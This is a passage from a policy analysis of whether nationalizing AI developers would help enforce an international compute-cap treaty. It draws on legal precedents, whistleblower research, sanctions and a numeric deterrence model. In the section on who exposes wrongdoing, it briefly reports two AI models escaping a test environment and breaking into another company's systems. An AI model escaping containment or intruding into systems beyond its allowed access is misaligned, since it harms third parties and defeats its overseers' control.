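The Department of Justice's *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985) concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency could not sue the Department of Energy for breaking hazardous waste law. Courts settle disputes between real opponents, and these agencies did not qualify because the president can dismiss the heads of both and order either to give way. The Energy Department still had to obey the law, but only the executive branch could make it do so.

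The opinion distinguished cases involving independent regulators, whose members the president could not freely dismiss. That distinction has since lost most of its force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, overturning the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. On the same day it let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job for the time being, citing the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). AI regulation has no such tradition, so if Congress created a regulator to police a state-run project, the president could probably dismiss its members.

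Federal agencies can be fined in some cases. EPA (2015) maintains that it can fine other agencies under the Clean Air Act because the Act's definition of a "person" includes them. State governments have their own interest in enforcing the law, and the president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. According to EPA's summary, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department over a uranium plant because Congress had not waived the federal government's immunity. Congress changed the hazardous waste law later that year to let states impose such fines. It could similarly let state attorneys general enforce a compute cap against a federal AI project.

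Secrecy could defeat that plan. In the 1990s, workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base in Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste in open pits. President Clinton exempted the base from disclosing information about its waste, and the courts dismissed the workers' claims because hearing them could have exposed military secrets.

Individual officials can be convicted when they act against government policy. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers who worked on chemical weapons at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground of mishandling hazardous waste. Officials who carry out a president's wishes are much safer from punishment. An independent prosecutor charged 14 people over the secret arms sales to Iran and the aid to the contras, and 11 were convicted or pleaded guilty. Appeals courts overturned two of the convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of the defendants.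 The law that provided for such prosecutors expired in 1999. Since 2024, former presidents have had broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

A president can protect a private company too. The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power a data centre near Memphis. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case (Environmental Protection Network, *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits*, 2026). The Act lets citizens sue polluters unless the government is already pursuing the case. The department now argues that it can end a citizen's lawsuit even if it does not intend to prosecute (E&E News, *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, this position is radical but follows from the Supreme Court's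 recent rulings on presidential power.

Prosecutors therefore mainly deter violations that the government does not want. A president who wanted a company to exceed the cap could often stop prosecutors from pursuing it, so taking over the developers would give up less protection against deliberate violations than it first appears. The company's executives would still risk prosecution under the next president, since prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges.

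### Rocky Flats

A government could own its AI laboratories and pay companies to run them, which might leave prosecutors with somebody to charge. The Department of Energy owned Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons, and paid Rockwell International to run it.

In June 1989 the FBI, the EPA and the Justice Department raided the plant and took 135 boxes of records. They collected another 49 boxes from Energy Department offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*, from the nonprofit NTI, describes the raid as the only time one US government agency has raided another.

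Rockwell lost the contract that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989) reported that the company also sued the government, arguing that the contract required it to break hazardous waste laws. Its argument had some merit, because there was no lawful way to treat or store some of the plant's waste.

The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) follows the grand jury of 23 citizens that heard the evidence. A worker testified that his foreman had told him to cap soft blocks of waste with concrete to fool inspectors. An Energy Department inspector said the plant's manager had built a fence to keep him away from the blocks after he reported leaks. By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three Energy Department managers, but the US attorney refused to sign the indictments.

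Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanours and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors pointed out that taxpayers had previously always paid such fines for the Energy Department's contractors. But a House subcommittee found that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at the plant while breaking the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The Justice Department denied that it had been lenient with anyone.

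One decision by the prosecutors bears directly on a treaty. They found that the plant had treated hazardous waste in an incinerator that did not meet legal requirements, but they brought no charge over it because, they told the court in a memorandum, the practice was "endorsed and directed by DOE at a broad institutional level". They did charge the contractor over some of its own failings.

A company running a government AI laboratory would probably be in the same position. It could end up in court for exceeding the cap to earn a bonus, but probably not for exceeding it on the president's orders. Using contractors would therefore preserve some of the deterrent against violations the government did not order, but very little of the deterrent against those it did.

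The deterrent would also depend on who paid. People living near Rocky Flats sued in 1990, and in 2016 Rockwell and its predecessor at the plant, Dow Chemical, agreed to pay them $375 million. Courthouse News reported that it was unclear how much of that the federal government would cover. An AI contract would need to state that the government will not pay the company's fines.

### Who exposes wrongdoing

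Courts can punish only what somebody has exposed. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identifies who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, journalists 13%, regulators from outside finance 13%, and auditors 10%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, revealed only 7%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and companies nearly always settled without admitting guilt.

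These figures also suggest how much scrutiny a state-run project would lose. Shareholders, auditors, financial analysts and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) revealed up to 38% of the frauds. The SEC and law firms that represent investors revealed another 10%, bringing the total to as much as 48%. A government project would have official auditors but, with no investors or share price, none of the others.

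Of the employees who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said that their employer had responded by dismissing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their job. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward.

Paying insiders to report fraud seems to work better. In healthcare, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Many healthcare frauds are against government programmes, and the False Claims Act gives people who report such fraud 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for some of them.

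A reward can be hard to collect, however. James Stone, an engineer at Rocky Flats, sued Rockwell under the False Claims Act for making false statements about the stored waste. The government joined the lawsuit and a court awarded damages, according to Quimbee's *Rockwell International Corporation v. United States*. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone could not share in the award because he was not the original source of the information behind the claims that succeeded.

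A contractor that falsely certified compliance with a compute cap might face the same kind of lawsuit. But if officials had ordered the violation, it would be hard to show that the contractor had deceived them. A treaty could instead provide for rewards from an international fund, so that they did not depend on a fine in the violating country's own courts.

People outside a company sometimes notice a problem before the company does. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. But this accident had a victim, and a secret training run on a developer's own chips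 would give outsiders much less to notice.

### Free speech and protected speech

Employees of AI companies can criticize the industry openly. Many signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition on slowing AI development. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there publicly estimated a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, as ABC News reported.

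The petition shows that staff at rival companies can organize and speak to the public without asking a government for permission, whereas many Americans with access to top-secret information must submit what they write about their work for official review before they publish it. But the petition accused no company of breaking a rule and did not ask any of them to slow down immediately. Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, so most employees risked little by signing.

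People who report a specific violation need stronger protection. The table compares the laws for AI company staff with the rules for employees of US intelligence agencies, which would be the most restrictive place to run a state project.

| Rules | Who can receive a report | What an employee can do about retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with power to investigate | Sue the company |
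| EU whistleblower law, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or public authorities, and in some cases the press | Go to a national court, where the employer must justify its treatment of the employee |
| The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The employer, federal regulators or Congress | Complain to the Labor Department, then sue for reinstatement and double back pay |
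| Rules for US intelligence staff | Inspectors general, senior officials or the congressional intelligence committees | Ask for a review inside the executive branch |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and only if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 itself. An engineer who saw a training run exceed a treaty's cap might not qualify. The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

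None of these laws was written for a secret government project. California could not apply its employment rules to a federal laboratory, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Some federal agencies protect employees more than the intelligence services do. Employees of most Energy Department laboratories, for example, can take retaliation complaints to outside bodies. But an agency can withdraw an employee's security clearance, which usually ends the person's career there, and courts rarely question its reasons.

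In 2019 an intelligence officer used the official channel for complaints by intelligence staff to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The intelligence agencies' inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, so it should have gone to Congress within a week. The acting director of national intelligence held it back on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it in late September, about six weeks after the officer filed it, because the inspector general had told the intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

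The complaint was about the president, but the channel eventually worked because one official was willing to lose his job and the opposition party controlled the House of Representatives. An engineer deciding whether to report a forbidden training run could not count on either.

### What share prices punish

Investors sometimes punish misconduct far more severely than courts do. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Lost reputation, which reduced sales and made borrowing more expensive, cost them more than seven times as much. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus about three more, mostly because of lost reputation.

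By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that when companies broke environmental laws, their market value fell only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. There was little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

The usual explanation is that accounting fraud harms investors and lenders, who will demand better terms before they trust the company again, while pollution mostly harms people who aren't dealing with the polluter and so have no business to withdraw.

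A developer that exceeded a compute cap would also mostly harm outsiders, including other countries and everyone exposed to a dangerous model, while its customers might get a better product. On this evidence, a treaty violation looks more like pollution than accounting fraud, so the market penalty would roughly match what investors expected governments to impose and would add little to a weak fine.

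The comparison changes if the company has also deceived its customers. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value within days in 2015, after American regulators revealed that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Besides breaking a pollution rule, Volkswagen had sold people cars that were not what it claimed, and investors expected enormous legal costs. If an AI developer lied to inspectors about a model's training, its business customers might similarly doubt its other safety claims.

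Governments can also use a treaty to increase the market penalty for violations. If every member had to ban the products of a company that broke the cap, the company would lose foreign customers, and chip suppliers and cloud providers might have to stop serving it. Investors would then have a reason to ask about compliance before a violation took place. Nationalizing developers would give up this possibility, though the present market penalty is probably too small for losing it to matter much.

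### Penalties on states

If no one at home can punish a state-run project, other countries have to punish the state. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions, visa bans and other familiar forms of pressure on countries that will not cooperate with their proposed treaty.

Sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of about 200 twentieth-century episodes. The success rate was about 50% when the aim was a modest policy change and about 30% when it was to weaken a country's military power. Giving up a powerful AI model would be more than a modest change. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition and accepted only 5 of the 40 successes it counted.

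These figures may understate how well sanctions deter, because when a threat works, no sanctions are imposed. Nicholas Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this has happened with nuclear weapons. After the United States made clear in the 1970s that it would cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb, countries that depended on American support rarely started weapons programmes, and those that still did had less to lose.

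Neither the United States nor China depends on the other in that way, though each can do the other serious harm. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other's goods to well over 100%, and China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The two governments cut back most of the tariffs within about five weeks, so a threat to sustain such measures for years would be hard to believe.

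Governments also stop punishing other countries when other priorities matter more. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. It lifted most of them in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, although both countries had kept their weapons.

The other parties can instead stop complying. The general law of treaties lets a country suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side. This penalty needs no court or outside help, but it hurts only a government that wants the treaty to survive. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which allowed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

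A more limited response might deter better. If one country exceeded the cap, the treaty could allow the other to do a training run of the same size. The violator would lose much of the advantage it had hoped to gain and the rest of the treaty could continue, but the second run would create another dangerous model.

All of these penalties also apply to governments whose AI developers are private, if the treaty makes those governments answerable for the companies. State control would not make the penalties any stronger.

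### Reporting to an international body

An insider who cannot safely report to the government could report to other countries. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because they can test many kinds of claim, from how a model was built to how many chips a factory made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat similarly proposed, for nuclear disarmament, that every country give its citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority.

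Past insiders had no such law. The Soviet scientists who exposed their country's biological weapons had to defect first. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear reactor, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, drugged him and took him home, where he spent 18 years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement. He was not reporting a treaty breach, because Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but his case shows what a government may do to an employee who reveals a secret project.

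Reports from outside official channels can still help inspectors. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz the following February and saw the enrichment plant. It remains disputed whether the group learned of the sites from its own sources or from a foreign intelligence service.

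An AI treaty could exempt reports to the inspectors from secrecy laws and let inspectors interview staff abroad, accompanied by their families. It could also guarantee asylum and a pension to employees who report a state-run project, since they would probably never work in the same field at home again. Inspectors would have to check each report against chip records or a site visit, because a rival's intelligence service could send false reports.

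A government planning to cheat could ignore the exemption and threaten its staff. It would then have to watch everyone who knew about the forbidden run, because a single engineer on holiday abroad could reveal it. A private developer's staff would be easier to protect, because they would usually be free to travel and their own government might want to hear from them.

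## A worked comparison with numbers

State control would change the number of developers, the chance of detection, and the gains and penalties of cheating. A calculation can show how large each change must be to alter the answer. The example is a country that has signed a treaty capping training compute, where either five private firms develop frontier AI under a domestic regulator or one state-run project does all of it. The inputs are illustrative, and gains and losses are in the same arbitrary unit.

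| Symbol | Meaning | Private firm | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Chance that a domestic regulator finds a violation within a year | 0.4 | 0 |
| w | Chance that an insider reports it | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| f | Chance that foreign intelligence finds it | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| t | Chance that treaty inspectors find it | 0 at first | 0 at first |
| D | Chance that at least one of them finds it | 0.71 | 0.37 |
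| G | Gain if nobody finds it | 10 | 100 |
| P | Loss if somebody does | 30 | 100 |
| q, s | Yearly chance of a violation | q = 5% for each firm | s, varied below |
| h | Yearly chance of a covert government project | Varied below | Included in s |

The state project has no independent regulator, and secrecy laws make its insiders less likely to talk. Foreign intelligence has the same chance in both columns because a state can hide a project better than a company but would also attract more spies.

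### The chance of discovery

A violation stays hidden only if every method misses it. If the methods work independently, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of missing it, so

D = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)(1 − f)(1 − t).

For a private firm without treaty inspections, D = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71. For the state project, D = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for running several imperfect checks in parallel. If a violation has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, it has a 1% chance of evading both.

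Inspectors would need about a 0.53 chance of finding a violation at the state project to raise its D to 0.71, the private firms' D without inspections. If inspectors also visited the firms and were equally likely to find a violation there, the firms' D would rise to 0.86, and the state project's would still be lower.

The private figure also depends on an honest regulator. If the regulator ignores violations, r is 0 and the firm's D falls to 0.51. If the firm's employees are also as reluctant to talk as those of a state project, D is 0.37 and ownership makes no difference.

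### When the penalty is large enough

A violator keeps G with probability 1 − D and loses P with probability D. On average it gains (1 − D)G − DP, which is positive only if D is below G/(G + P). Deterrence therefore requires a detection probability above that threshold.

| Case | G | P | D needed | D available | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.71 | Yes |
| State project | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 | No |
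| State project, with inspections at t = 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 | Yes |
| State project, facing double the penalty | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Yes |
| State project that expects half the gain | 50 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Private firm that expects as much gain as a state | 100 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.71 | No |

The first two rows favour private development, but fairly small changes would reverse that result. Inspections with a 0.21 chance of success would be enough to deter the state project, although they would need a 0.53 chance to make it as easy to catch as a firm. A company that thought a forbidden model would make it dominant might not be deterred at all.

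The formula assumes that a violator loses its gain if discovered. If the forbidden model has already served its purpose, the violator keeps G either way and the threshold becomes G/P. The firm's threshold then rises to 0.33, which is still below its chance of being discovered. The state's rises to 1, so even certain discovery would only make it indifferent between cheating and complying.

### Five firms or one project

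On these numbers, a calculating firm would never cheat, so the 5% yearly rate covers carelessness, bad judgement and the occasional firm that expects an unusually large gain. With five firms, each with this rate, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A state-run project does better on this measure if its yearly rate, s, is below 23%.

Undetected violations may matter more, because other countries cannot respond to them. Each firm has a 0.05 × 0.294 chance of an undetected violation each year, or about 7% for the five together. The state project's chance is 0.63s, which is lower only if s is below about 11%. If s is 15%, the state project is less likely than the five firms to violate the treaty, but more likely to do so undetected (9% against 7%).

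So far the private case has left out violations by the government itself. A president who leaves the companies in private hands could still order a secret training run at a military site. The next table adds that risk, on the assumption that such a project would be as hard to find as one under state control.

| Covert government project (h) | Any violation, private case | Hidden violation, private case | State project hides less if s is below |
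|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 7% | 11% |
| 5% | 26% | 10% | 16% |
| 10% | 30% | 13% | 21% |
| 20% | 38% | 19% | 30% |

Private development looks worse if the government is already inclined to cheat, but that government would probably be at least as inclined to cheat with a state-run project, so the useful comparison is between s and h. In every row, the state project produces fewer hidden violations only if taking over the companies raises the chance of a government violation by less than about 10 or 11 percentage points. For violations of any kind, the limit is about 20 points.

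Two other changes favour private development. If the government licensed only two firms, the chance of a violation by any firm would fall from 23% to about 10%, without a state takeover. A state project with all five firms' chips could also do a much larger forbidden run than any one firm. If its violation would be five times as harmful as a firm's, s would have to be below 5% for the state project to do less expected harm than the five firms, leaving out covert projects.

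State control compares better if the firms are less careful. If each of the five firms has a 10% chance of violating the treaty in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%, and the chance of a hidden violation is about 14%. The state project then does better on both measures as long as s is below about 22%, again leaving out covert projects.

### If only one country nationalizes

Suppose that the United States and China each have five private firms and a 5% yearly chance of a covert government project. The chance that at least one of the two countries violates the treaty in a given year is 46%. If only the United States nationalizes, and its national project has a 10% yearly chance of violating the treaty, the overall chance falls to 34%. If both countries nationalize at that rate, it falls to 19%. If the rate for a national project is 40% instead, nationalization raises the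 overall chance, to 56% if only the United States nationalizes and 64% if both countries do.

These figures hold only if China's behaviour doesn't change. If an American takeover alarmed Beijing enough to raise its chance of starting a covert project from 5% to 22%, that would cancel the fall from 46% to 34%. State control could therefore make the United States more compliant without making the treaty any safer.

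One-sided nationalization would also leave China less sure of American compliance than the United States would be of Chinese compliance. Suppose each country thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating, and neither discovers any cheating for a year. The American estimate should then fall to about 7%, using a D of 0.71, while the Chinese estimate should fall only to about 14%, using a D of 0.37. This comparison optimistically assumes that Chinese regulators would share what they found.

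Harack and colleagues point out that how much remaining suspicion a country can accept is a political judgement, and that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. China might accept 14% for a treaty it badly wanted, or demand more intrusive inspections in the United States than it allowed at home.

### When the methods fail together

The multiplication in the first step is valid only if one method's failure doesn't make another's more likely. But a skilful violator would try to defeat all the methods at once, for example by using a small, remote site and a few loyal engineers.

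Suppose half of all violations are too well hidden for anyone to find, while each method is twice as likely as before to find the rest. Each method's average success rate is unchanged, but the private firm's D falls from 0.71 to 0.48 and the state project's from 0.37 to 0.34. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 14 because private development's advantage came from combining more methods.

Adding methods also helps less. If half of all violations are undetectable, D cannot exceed 0.5, however many inspectors the treaty employs. The state project's break-even point is also 0.5, so inspections alone could not push D past it.

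The methods can also strengthen one another. According to the political science site Good Authority, stricter inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency tended to coincide with better intelligence assessments of nuclear programmes, partly because the presence of inspectors makes secret work harder to hide. If inspections at t = 0.3 also raised f from 0.3 to 0.5, the state project's D would rise from 0.56 to 0.69.

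But an article in War on the Rocks argues that with AI, improving one part of verification can worsen another. Better analysis of inspection data would catch more violations but also reveal more of the host's secrets. The host might then allow less access, so an improvement that should raise t could end up lowering it.

A violator can also choose where to cheat. Harack and colleagues imagine a monitoring system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a country's computing hardware. If violations were spread randomly across the hardware, the system would catch 80% of them. A government that knew which chips were in the other 20% would use those, and the system would catch none.

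### What published estimates suggest

The closest published figure concerns chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends on a guess about what share of the diverted chips investigators and journalists had already noticed. The median guess was 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

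A detection probability of 25% would put the private firm exactly at its break-even point. At 10%, the penalty would have to rise from 30 to 90 to deter it. The smuggling estimate is an imperfect guide, though, because it measures the share of chips noticed over several years, while treaty enforcement depends on the chance of finding one violation in time to respond. The estimate also doesn't measure how often governments are caught.

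Whether foreign intelligence can find a data centre depends heavily on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s. They warn that the result comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

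If f is 0.9 for a large undeclared site, D is 0.96 for a private firm and 0.91 for a state project, so ownership hardly matters. If f is 0 for a small undeclared site, D falls to 0.58 for the firm and 0.10 for the state. Small sites could break a cap, since 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. Large sites can also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

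The figures for insiders have less support. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues assume that such programmes can work in open settings such as academic research, but not for secret government projects. Setting w to 0 for the state project lowers its D from 0.37 to 0.30. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check limits on AI research, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

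Past cases suggest that both values of D are too high as yearly chances. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that the Eisenhower administration discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly decided to start the programme and at least two years after the vast construction work began. Chinese companies' use of CFC-11 stayed hidden for about five years, and the Soviet biological weapons programme for 14. If the yearly chance of detection had been 0.71 for the companies and 0.37 for the Soviet programme, the odds of staying hidden that long would have been roughly 1 in 450 and 1 in 650.

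These cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they exaggerate how hard violations are to find. But if the yearly chance of detection were 13% for firms and 5% for states, a firm would have about an even chance of hiding a violation for five years, and a state for 14. To deter cheating at those rates, the firm's penalty would have to rise from 30 to about 67, and the state's from 100 to 1,900.

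The 5% violation rate for firms may also be too high. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Its plan is for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly under verification, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

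That is equivalent to about 6% a year. If five firms each had a 5% yearly chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation within ten years would be 92%, so either most company violations would do the deal little harm or 5% is too high. If the five firms together had only a 6% yearly chance of a violation, a state-run project would need a yearly chance below 6% to do better, again leaving out covert projects.
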